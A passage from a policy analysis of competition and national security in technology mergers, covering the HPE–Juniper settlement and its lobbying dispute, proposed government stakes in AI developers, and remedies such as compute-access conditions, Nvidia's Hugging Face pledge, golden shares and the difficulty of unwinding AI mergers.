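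No authority had made a final decision, so the case never showed how Britain would have weighed competition against security. Britain may not have needed to weigh them against each other, since both concerns arose from chipmakers and governments relying on Arm because it didn't compete with its customers. Britain published little about the security risk, but an outsider can see how it would follow from the CMA's findings.

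In Britain, the CMA and the Cabinet Office would now review a similar deal separately. The Cabinet Office would probably finish first, so ministers might have to decide whether losing a neutral supplier endangered national security before the CMA had established whether rivals would lose access.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The Commission and the CMA cleared the deal that August, but the Justice Department sued to block it in January 2025. The department's case concerned the wireless networks that large organisations use. HPE and Juniper ranked second and third in the American market for these networks, and together with Cisco, the leader, they held more than 70% of it.

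The department settled on 27 June 2025, less than two weeks before the trial was due to begin. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the two sides had discussed.

| Proposal | In the settlement? |
|---|---|
| Sell Juniper's networking business for offices and branches, including Mist, the wireless business behind its growth | No |
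| Sell Instant On, an HPE product line for smaller businesses, with about 0.1% of the market | Yes |
| Auction a non-exclusive licence to Mist's AI software for finding network faults, and transfer up to 55 staff | Yes |
| Promise not to raise prices by more than inflation for 12 months | No |
| Invest more than $70 billion in the United States over five years | No |

The department's antitrust lawyers had wanted the first of these and had told HPE that a licence was inadequate. HPE bypassed them and went to the department's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, and the acting associate attorney general, Stanley Woodward, who agreed the final terms.

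### The dispute over lobbying

HPE had hired William Levi, Mike Davis and Arthur Schwartz, advisers with connections in the administration. Schwartz concentrated on the security agencies, and in May 2025 he and HPE's chief legal officer met the deputy director of the CIA and a senior Pentagon official.

Roger Alford, deputy to antitrust chief Gail Slater, testified that Slater said Davis had threatened to "destroy" her job over the settlement. The testimony is second-hand, but the court noted that the department and HPE did not meaningfully contest the states' detailed account of how the settlement came about. The department dismissed Alford and another senior antitrust official, William Rinner, in July 2025 for what it called insubordination. Slater left in February 2026.

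Axios' *U.S. intelligence intervened with DOJ to push HPE-Juniper merger* (2025) reported the administration's explanation for the settlement, which an unnamed senior national security official called "critical to countering Huawei and China". A source told Fortune (2025) that Huawei had an advantage in some foreign markets because it offered everything a network needed, and that HPE and Juniper together could do the same.

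That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the terms of the settlement. Cisco, another American company, already sold a complete range, and the Justice Department objected only to the overlap between HPE's and Juniper's wireless equipment. HPE might have kept Juniper's routers, sold its wireless business and still offered foreign customers a complete range. HPE said separating the business was infeasible, and the states barely challenged this. A written security assessment could have explained why countering Huawei required both wireless businesses, but none has become public.

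### The court's review

The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. Congress passed it after allegations that the conglomerate ITT had offered to help pay for the Republican convention in return for a favourable settlement. Twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the HPE case to oppose the settlement, and Judge P. Casey Pitts let them question those involved.

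Pitts found two breaches of the act. HPE should have disclosed its meetings with the CIA, the Pentagon and others, even if nobody there discussed the settlement, and the department should have disclosed the other remedies it had considered. Pitts still approved the settlement on 12 August 2026. The states had uncovered the missing information, so the breaches had done no lasting harm.

Pitts based the decision on what would happen if the court refused. He accepted that the merger might reduce competition and that the remedies would provide only limited help. But the department could lose at trial, partly because the merged company's share of about 27% was below the 30% at which the Supreme Court has presumed harm. The department could also drop the case, which would leave HPE with no obligations. HPE had already owned Juniper for more than a year.

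Both sides claimed that the ruling supported them. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* describes the settlement as approved "under duress", a phrase that doesn't appear in the order. In MLex's *'Politically motivated charade' on HPE-Juniper should end now, US DOJ official says* (2026), a department official points out that no customer objected during the public comment period. HPE told Anderson of the Daily Journal that the disclosure problems were procedural. Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) asked whether the Tunney Act was now a dead letter.

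The experts have a point, because a judge who must compare a weak settlement with no settlement will nearly always approve the weak one. The court also never examined the security argument. Pitts wrote that the record contained no evidence of wider effects on the public, apart from the states' concerns about good governance. Any further challenge to the merger would require a new case, which the states remain free to bring.

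### Should security officials have a say before antitrust cases begin?

In *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement*, Pearl (2026), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that antitrust remedies can change America's technological position relative to China. Pearl wants security experts to assess those effects before the government commits to a case. Pearl's colleague Surnow (2026), in *National Security and Competition Policy*, proposes a two-test standard for judging the security implications of antitrust actions. The standard would also help officials decide when to look beyond consumer welfare, the usual American antitrust standard, which focuses on harm to customers. Technology companies have promoted similar ideas. *FTC, DOJ Antitrust Enforcers Must Not Jeopardize Consumers’ Welfare*, a page from the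 industry lobby group CCIA, quotes an earlier CSIS report that urged the FTC and DOJ to build security into their analysis.

Slater takes the opposite view, and disagreed when HPE argued in June 2025 that mergers creating "national champions" would make the country safer. Since leaving office, Slater has argued for keeping AI markets open, and Bologa quotes a warning that AI could raise "nearly every classic antitrust issue" at once. Laskai and Foster (2024) go further and treat antitrust as a tool of national security. They want to preserve the advantages of large technology companies without relying on concentrated markets. Ten civil society groups made a similar argument about Nvidia and Hugging Face, telling competition authorities that an investigation could protect Europe's strategic autonomy as well as competition.

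Security arguments have long affected American antitrust. Laskai and Foster write that during the Second World War, the Justice Department dropped or postponed cases against Standard Oil, DuPont and General Electric, among others. Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher, examined precedents like these to see how the government might treat AI companies. Over the past century, economic considerations have gradually gained weight when they conflicted with security, and presidents have often settled these conflicts.

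Pearl and Slater could both accept that officials should consider security and still disagree about what makes a country strong. Supporters of scale think only very large companies can pay for the research and equipment needed to keep up with China, while supporters of competition think companies spend more and work faster when they might lose customers.

AT&T's history offers some evidence for each. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate the telephone monopoly from its manufacturing arm. The Pentagon, which relied on AT&T's laboratories, argued against a break-up, and in 1956 the government settled the case by requiring AT&T to license its patents instead. AT&T stayed whole and kept producing important research. But Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that the licences led to a lasting increase in inventions by other companies. Most of the increase came outside telecommunications,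 an industry where AT&T could still shut out rivals. The settlement may have worked well because it kept a large laboratory intact while giving other companies wide access to its results.

Arm's later history supports the case for rivalry more than the case for scale. Nvidia told the CMA that Arm would struggle to invest enough on its own. Arm went public in 2023 at about $54 billion, well above the price Nvidia had agreed to pay, and has continued to expand. The AI boom helped, and nobody could have counted on it in 2021, but approving the merger to save Arm would still have been a mistake. The case for scale is stronger for frontier AI than it was for chip design because training costs keep rising, though a merger isn't the only way to achieve scale.

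The other disagreement is about whom to trust. Intelligence officers know things about foreign rivals that antitrust lawyers don't, and they can't publish all of it. But they know less about how markets work, and a company's lobbyists may be the first people to explain the deal to them. Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* reports Woodward's view that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders, who answer to an elected president, merely to defer to unelected officials. Their accountability to the president is a good reason for the leaders to make the final decision, but it doesn't show that a secret security claim is true.

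The early consultation Pearl proposes would have improved the HPE case in one respect. If the department's lawyers had asked the intelligence agencies about Huawei during their investigation, which ran throughout 2024, they could have tested the answer against their own evidence and perhaps designed a remedy around it. Instead, HPE's lobbyist took the Huawei argument to the CIA four months after the lawsuit began.

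But early consultation could also hide the decision completely. The public learned about HPE's meetings because the government had filed a lawsuit and a judge had to approve the settlement. If security officials had persuaded the Justice Department not to sue, there would have been no settlement for a judge to review and no documents for the states to demand.

A reasonable compromise would be for the agencies to consult early and keep a record. The security agency would sign an assessment that named the expected benefit, explained why that benefit required this merger, and compared the remedies the antitrust lawyers were considering. It would also list every contact with the companies. A judge could read the secret parts in private if the government settled, and an inspector general or a congressional committee could read them if it decided not to sue.

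### The state as shareholder

In 2026 the Trump administration discussed taking shares in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the public could become "a partner with the companies". Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50% public stake that same week. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5% stake from each leading developer.

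The 5% stake that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government would be worth about $43 billion at the company's last reported valuation. If a ruling against an OpenAI merger reduced the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose more than $4 billion on paper. It would also have a reason to treat harshly any developer that hadn't given it shares. Abdullahi (2026) notes the concern about regulatory conflicts in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

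If the government held equal stakes in every developer, it would have no financial reason to favour one over another, but it would gain if the whole industry became less competitive and more profitable. Putting non-voting shares in an independent fund would help more, especially if antitrust and security officials had no role in managing it, although the president whose government owned the shares would still appoint the people who ran the reviews.

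### The request to slow down together

Some developers have asked for permission to cooperate without merging. They approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow AI development together, and the administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Senators had already tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

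That month, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies broke the law by publicly agreeing to slow down (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and suggest another way to organise safety talks.

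The developers may sincerely fear what they are building and still profit from an agreement that spares them the cost of racing. The Defense Production Act offers a narrower option than a broad exemption. It lets the government approve specific agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that keep to the terms gain a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement wouldn't achieve the same purpose.

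An antitrust exemption that let developers agree on when to release new models would also affect merger review. An official who approves a merger because four strong developers would remain is relying on those four to compete. Under the exemption, the official would have to reconsider whether they still count as four separate competitors.

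## Conditions, prohibitions and the unwinding of completed deals

An authority that finds a merger harmful can approve it with conditions instead of blocking it, which preserves any benefits the merger brings. Most conditions leave the merged company with the ability, and often the incentive, to cause the same harm, so officials may have to monitor it for years.

| Response | What speaks for it | Cost of policing it | How failure shows |
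|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance with monitoring | The benefits arrive at once | Low: officials read regular reports | Service or prices get worse, and officials have no condition to enforce |
| Promises about conduct | The company stays whole but must treat rivals fairly | High: someone checks its behaviour for years | Rivals complain of delays, and the company has a technical excuse for each |
| Mitigation agreement | It targets a specific security risk | High: audits, inspections and cleared staff | A breach comes to light late, or never |
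| Sale of part of the business | An independent owner has its own reasons to compete | Moderate, mostly in the first two years | The new owner loses customers or sells up |
| Prohibition | The companies stay separate | Very low | They get the same result through a licence and a hiring deal |
| Unwinding | It can restore a lost competitor | High until the separation is complete | The separated company is too weak to compete |

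Promises about conduct have a poor reputation among antitrust lawyers, partly because of Live Nation. In 2010 the Justice Department let the concert promoter merge with Ticketmaster if it promised not to punish venues for using other ticket sellers. In 2019 the department said Live Nation had repeatedly broken the promise. It extended the order by five and a half years and added a monitor and a $1 million penalty for each breach. In 2024 it sued to break up the company.

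A sale needs less supervision, but the buyer has to survive as a competitor. When T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, the Justice Department required the companies to sell a prepaid phone business to Dish, which was supposed to build a fourth national network. In 2025 Dish's parent gave up on that plan and agreed to sell much of its radio spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX for about $40 billion.

In a merger between a developer and a cloud provider, the easiest asset to sell may be a stake in another developer. If Amazon bought Anthropic, officials would probably want Amazon to sell its stake of roughly 5% in OpenAI. Data centres are harder to sell because the buyer also needs power contracts, a supply of new chips and the engineers who run the site. Licensing technology, as in the HPE–Juniper settlement, is easier than selling a business but gives the new competitor fewer resources.

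### How mitigation agreements work and fail

A mitigation agreement binds the parties to conditions that reduce a national security risk. Before CFIUS signs one, US law requires it to consider whether the terms will be effective and whether officials can verify and monitor compliance. One or more of its member agencies then oversee the agreement. A typical agreement requires a government-approved security officer, an outside auditor, records of who had access to sensitive systems, and inspections.

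For a breach, CFIUS can fine a company $5 million or a sum based on the value of the deal or of its stake, whichever is greatest. The largest penalty it has announced, against T-Mobile in 2024, was $60 million, or roughly seven hours of the company's revenue. T-Mobile, which has a German parent, had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and had not reported some incidents promptly. It blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. A developer and a cloud provider would face the same risk when combining their systems in the months after closing.

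Software is especially hard to inspect. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, offered to let the American company Oracle inspect the app's source code. The US government told a court in 2024 that the code had two billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. ByteDance would have changed much of the code in that time. Model weights are even harder to inspect because nobody can read them line by line. An agreement about weights should therefore focus on who can copy them and where they are stored.

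The Trump administration's investment memorandum of February 2025 called for fewer open-ended agreements and for concrete actions that companies can complete within a set time. This approach suits a requirement to move weights into a secure building, but it poorly suits risks that last as long as the merged company does, such as the leak of a rival's data.

### Conditions for a developer–cloud merger

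| Condition | Harm it addresses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed compute for rival developers | The provider starves or delays competitors | Compare orders, delivery dates and prices with those for its own developer |
| A ban on exclusivity | Rivals can't sell through the cloud, or the developer can't sell elsewhere | Read new contracts, including discounts that depend on loyalty |
| Barriers around rivals' technical data | The provider's model team learns what rivals are training | Examine access logs and staff transfers |
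| A right to move models to another cloud | Customers and developers can't leave | Move a working model in a timed test |
| Separate custody of model weights | Cloud administrators or intruders copy them | Hire testers to try to extract them |
| Security-cleared directors | Owners override security rules | Read the minutes and interview the directors privately |
| Continuity of supply for government users | The company cuts off a ministry | Run the ministry's copy without the company's help |

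A ban on exclusivity is easy to police, but the provider can get much of the same effect with a loyalty discount, which a developer loses if it buys elsewhere. The ban should therefore also cover these discounts, as well as minimum purchases that use up nearly all of a customer's budget.

The barrier around rivals' data has a close precedent. When Broadcom bought the software company VMware in 2023, the European Commission required it to separate the staff who certified a competitor's hardware from those who designed its own. Engineers at a cloud company who manage a rival's training run can see how many chips it uses and when it restarts, so they should not be able to move to the in-house model team for about a year. A complete barrier is unrealistic because the executives who decide how many chips to buy need to know what every large customer has ordered.

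From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will bar cloud providers from charging customers for switching, but a developer may still have to rewrite software for different chips. A useful right to switch would also require the provider to hand over technical documentation and keep the old service running during the transfer.

Separate custody means the people who run the data centre can't decrypt or export the weights by themselves. The developer's security team might hold the keys and require two people to approve any copy. This limits the closer collaboration that might justify the merger. Officials could apply the rule only to the most capable models.

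Directors with security clearances can hear about classified threats and refuse requests for access, provided the owners can't remove them. One case ended in an $8.5 million penalty in 2024 after CFIUS found that a company's majority shareholders had arranged to remove all its independent directors. This left the company without a security director, and its security committee stopped functioning. An agreement should require the government's consent before a director with this role leaves.

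A copy of a model that government users can run themselves is more valuable to them than a promise never to withdraw it. If a ministry would need 12 months to replace the model, the company should have to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing it and provide security updates throughout that period. The agreement should also specify which military uses the model must support, because having a copy doesn't ensure continuity if the model refuses those tasks.

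Some of these conditions conflict. Guaranteed compute brings outside developers into the data centre, while separate custody is meant to keep people out, so the company may need to keep rivals' work and its own most sensitive weights in different buildings.

### Two versions of a compute-access condition

A company that wanted as little constraint as possible might offer this:

> The merged company will continue to provide competing AI developers with access to computing services on fair and reasonable terms, subject to availability.

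It would be very hard to prove that the company had broken this promise. The company decides what is available, so it can always reserve the newest chips for itself and say there are none left. "Fair and reasonable" has no numerical definition, and a rival could complain only to a court, which might need two years to decide whether a three-month delay was unfair.

An enforceable version might have these terms, with illustrative figures:

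1. **Quantity.** For seven years, the company offers at least 30% of its AI chip-hours to developers in which it holds no shares. It counts each generation of chip separately and may reuse capacity that nobody has ordered for 60 days.
2. **Price.** The price per chip-hour is no more than the company's audited cost plus 25%.
3. **Delivery.** The company delivers within 90 days of an order. It gives outside developers each new type of chip no later than 30 days after its own developer gets it.
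4. **Auditor.** The authority chooses a technical auditor, and the company pays. The auditor reads the scheduling and delivery records and reports every quarter.
5. **Penalty.** The company automatically pays the customer twice the price of any capacity it delivers late. After two bad quarters in a year, the authority can order it to sell data centres.

The price is tied to cost because requiring the company to charge others what it charges its own developer would be useless. The company could charge everyone a very high price, and its own developer's payments would only move money within the group.

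The penalty can be calculated with the same arithmetic as the harm. In the earlier example of late chips, the delay cost the provider $150 million in profit and the rival $1 billion in sales. If the provider's own developer captured 60% of those sales at a 50% margin, it would earn $300 million, for a net gain of $150 million. If the auditor caught half of such delays, the penalty would have to exceed $300 million to make them unprofitable. A fixed fine of $5 million would be too small to deter them, but under the fifth term the company would owe $400 million if the late capacity was worth $200 million.

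The detailed version has drawbacks too. Some chips might sit idle for 60 days, and the company might build less if it had to share 30% of whatever it built. Seven years is a long time in AI, so the authority should be able to end the condition early if compute becomes plentiful.

China imposed the closest real precedent on Nvidia. In April 2020, after a yearlong investigation that Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) describes, its market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, subject to conditions. Nvidia had to give customers in China fair access to its processors and Mellanox's equipment, without forced bundles or discriminatory terms, according to CTech's *What’s behind China’s late investigation into Nvidia’s acquisition of Mellanox?*

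In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had not complied. PBS reported that the one-sentence announcement mentioned no punishment, though the law allows fines of up to 10% of the previous year's revenue (Caixin Global, 2025). Observers largely took the finding as a message to Washington during trade talks (Fortune, 2025). That November the White House said China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce.

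A vague condition gives officials a similar freedom to the company's, because they can find a breach when it suits them. In the Mellanox case, American export rules had stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. A compute-access condition should therefore also specify what the company owes a customer it may not legally supply.

### Nvidia's pledge on Hugging Face

When Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face." Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, also promised that the platform would keep supporting multiple clouds and chips from multiple makers. The pledge is voluntary and has no end date, monitor or penalty. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust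 fault line* predicts that neutrality between chips will become the central issue in the antitrust reviews.

Nvidia has reasons to keep the promise. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that neutrality is a large part of why developers use the site. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told reporters that the platform can grow only if developers trust it, so "we are incentivized and motivated to keep this open and neutral" (Fierce Network, *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, added that nearly all its software is open source, so unhappy users can copy it and develop their own version. SiliconANGLE considers this threat the real check on Nvidia.

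The threat is weaker than it sounds, because a competitor can copy the code in an afternoon but would then have to pay to store the models and persuade developers to move. Nvidia could also support AMD's chips late without breaking the pledge, because nobody would be required to use Nvidia's.

The pledge doesn't cover what Nvidia will learn from the platform's usage data, which will probably include the datasets that customers download, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Hugging Face once turned down a reported $500 million from Nvidia to stay independent, according to Fortune's *It's official* (2026).

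A chief executive's promise also depends on who holds the job. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned 11 days later, after the White House intervened. A successor could have reinterpreted the pledge without breaking any contract. President Trump said Nvidia's directors "decided to do what we wanted them to do", which may not reassure rivals who hope his administration will police the company.

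Nvidia said in 2024 that it would make Run:ai's software open source. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia’s Planned Acquisition of Run:ai* warned officials not to rely on that promise. In April 2025 Nvidia released the scheduler, one of the product's main components, under an open licence, but it continued to sell the full product. The promise did not specify how much Nvidia would release or when, so both Nvidia and the Institute can claim to have been right.

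The Hugging Face pledge hasn't really been tested because the purchase hasn't closed, but officials could prepare a test now. They could record how long each of the 1,000 most downloaded models took to work properly on AMD's and Google's chips, then repeat the measurement every six months after closing. To make the pledge binding, they could set the initial delay as the maximum allowed, restrict the company's access to rivals' usage data, and require it to pay an auditor for ten years.

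### The US Steel golden share

A golden share gives its holder special powers, usually vetoes, however small a stake it represents. The US government obtained one in June 2025 when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $14.9 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase that January, but President Trump allowed it after the companies signed a mitigation agreement and issued the share.

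Trump can stop US Steel from moving jobs abroad, closing or idling plants, or cutting planned investment under most conditions, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a republished Bloomberg Law article. The company also needs his consent to change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh. Trump holds these powers personally while in office, after which they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) attacked the arrangement for making strategic business decisions depend on one politician's approval.

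The government used the share within three months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the veto. The company reversed its decision without a formal veto.

The share also affected US Steel's 2026 wage negotiations. Labour experts told Bloomberg Law that the union began with job protections it would normally have had to bargain for, and that competitor Cleveland-Cliffs might have to match them. But the veto doesn't stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants in America, which was one of the union's main fears. One expert said the constraints had slowed the negotiations. Another, Alvin Velazquez, called the share "a wild card" in the hands of a president not known for supporting unions. *How Steelworkers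 Might Shape the Midterm Elections* (Noah, 2026) argued that the share put Trump in a bind. Because he can prevent closures, he will presumably be blamed for any that happen.

These disputes are about jobs rather than the security risk that CFIUS exists to address. The government can use a golden share without proving harm, and the share lasts until somebody gives it up. In an AI company, a president could use similar powers to influence which customers get scarce compute or what a model will say.

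Britain has kept narrower golden shares in defence companies. Its share in the weapons maker BAE Systems mainly limits foreign ownership and requires British directors. A government that wanted a golden share in a frontier developer could limit its veto to decisions to move model weights abroad, sell the company to a foreign buyer or stop serving the armed forces. It could give the veto to a department, require written reasons for using it and set an expiry date. Most of these terms could equally go into a mitigation agreement, which a court could interpret.

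### How well remedies have worked

The best American evidence on merger remedies comes from the FTC's 2017 study of its own merger orders from 2006 to 2012. Every sale of a complete, working business preserved competition, compared with about 70% of sales of selected assets. In its 2005 study of 40 decisions, the European Commission judged 57% of the remedies fully effective and found few cases in which promises of access had worked.

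The economist John Kwoka compared studies of prices after American mergers and found larger price increases where officials relied on conduct conditions than where they required the companies to sell assets. Michael Vita and David Osinski, economists at the FTC, objected that Kwoka's sample was too small and his methods unreliable. Officials also tend to use conduct conditions when a supplier buys a customer, so the two groups of mergers may have differed from the start.

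These studies support selling a whole business where possible, but none covered AI, and the businesses they examined changed more slowly than an AI developer does. An AI model business that loses access to new chips for six months could fail even if it had everything it needed when it left the merger.

There is much less evidence about security conditions. CFIUS imposed two penalties in its history before 2023 and six more by August 2024. At the end of 2023 it was monitoring 246 agreements and sets of conditions. The low number of penalties could mean that companies mostly comply, or that officials miss breaches or settle them quietly. Nobody outside the government can calculate how often an agreement prevented a theft.

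Conditions are uncommon. CFIUS attached them to about 7% of full notices in 2025. Germany imposed mitigation measures in about 2% of the cases it concluded that year, while notifications rose by around 30% to a record 339, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Britain issued one conditional order for roughly every 165 notifications in the year to March 2026. The American rate is higher partly because most US filings are voluntary, so harmless deals are less likely to reach CFIUS.

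### Why AI mergers are hard to reverse

A company can sell shares in a day, and some acquired businesses are fairly easy to separate from their buyers. The CMA made Meta sell Giphy, a library of animated images that had stayed separate during the review. Even so, Meta sold it for $53 million in 2023, after paying a reported $400 million in 2020.

An AI developer is much harder to separate from its buyer after integration. Its researchers may have joined the buyer's teams, and no authority can order them to return to the developer. Whether or not they return, they keep what they learned at both companies. Meta's return of Manus had the same limitation.

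The weights are harder to divide than the staff. If the buyer continues training the developer's model on its own data, the training adjusts billions of numbers at once, so no part of the resulting model belongs to only one company. An authority could give each company a copy, but the buyer would then keep everything it had gained. It could give the developer back the last version from before the merger, which might be a year out of date. It could also order the companies to delete the joint model, as the FTC ordered the photo company Everalbum to do in 2021 with models it had trained on improperly used pictures. Deletion would take away the buyer's advantage but would not give customers a new competitor.

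Combined data and infrastructure also make a completed merger harder to undo. The companies may have merged their customer records into one database, and the developer may have rewritten its software for the buyer's chips and let its contracts with other cloud providers lapse. After a separation, the developer would then depend on its former owner for compute, perhaps for years. It would need a condition requiring that owner to keep supplying it, which is the kind of condition officials had hoped to avoid by ordering the separation.

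Officials can keep a merger reversible if they act before integration begins. Illumina was able to spin off Grail in 2024 partly because the European Commission had ordered it to run the two companies separately. For an AI merger, such an order should stop the buyer from using the developer's weights or data for training, keep research teams apart, and preserve the developer's contracts with other cloud providers. It should also guarantee the developer enough money and compute to train its next model, because a developer that stops training new models soon falls behind the frontier.

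Keeping the companies separate after closing is expensive, especially for a developer with heavy losses that needed the merger to stay in business. It also delays any real benefit from combining them. An authority should therefore require a long separation only for deals it might plausibly prohibit, and should try to decide before closing, when prohibition would do little harm beyond the loss of the deal.
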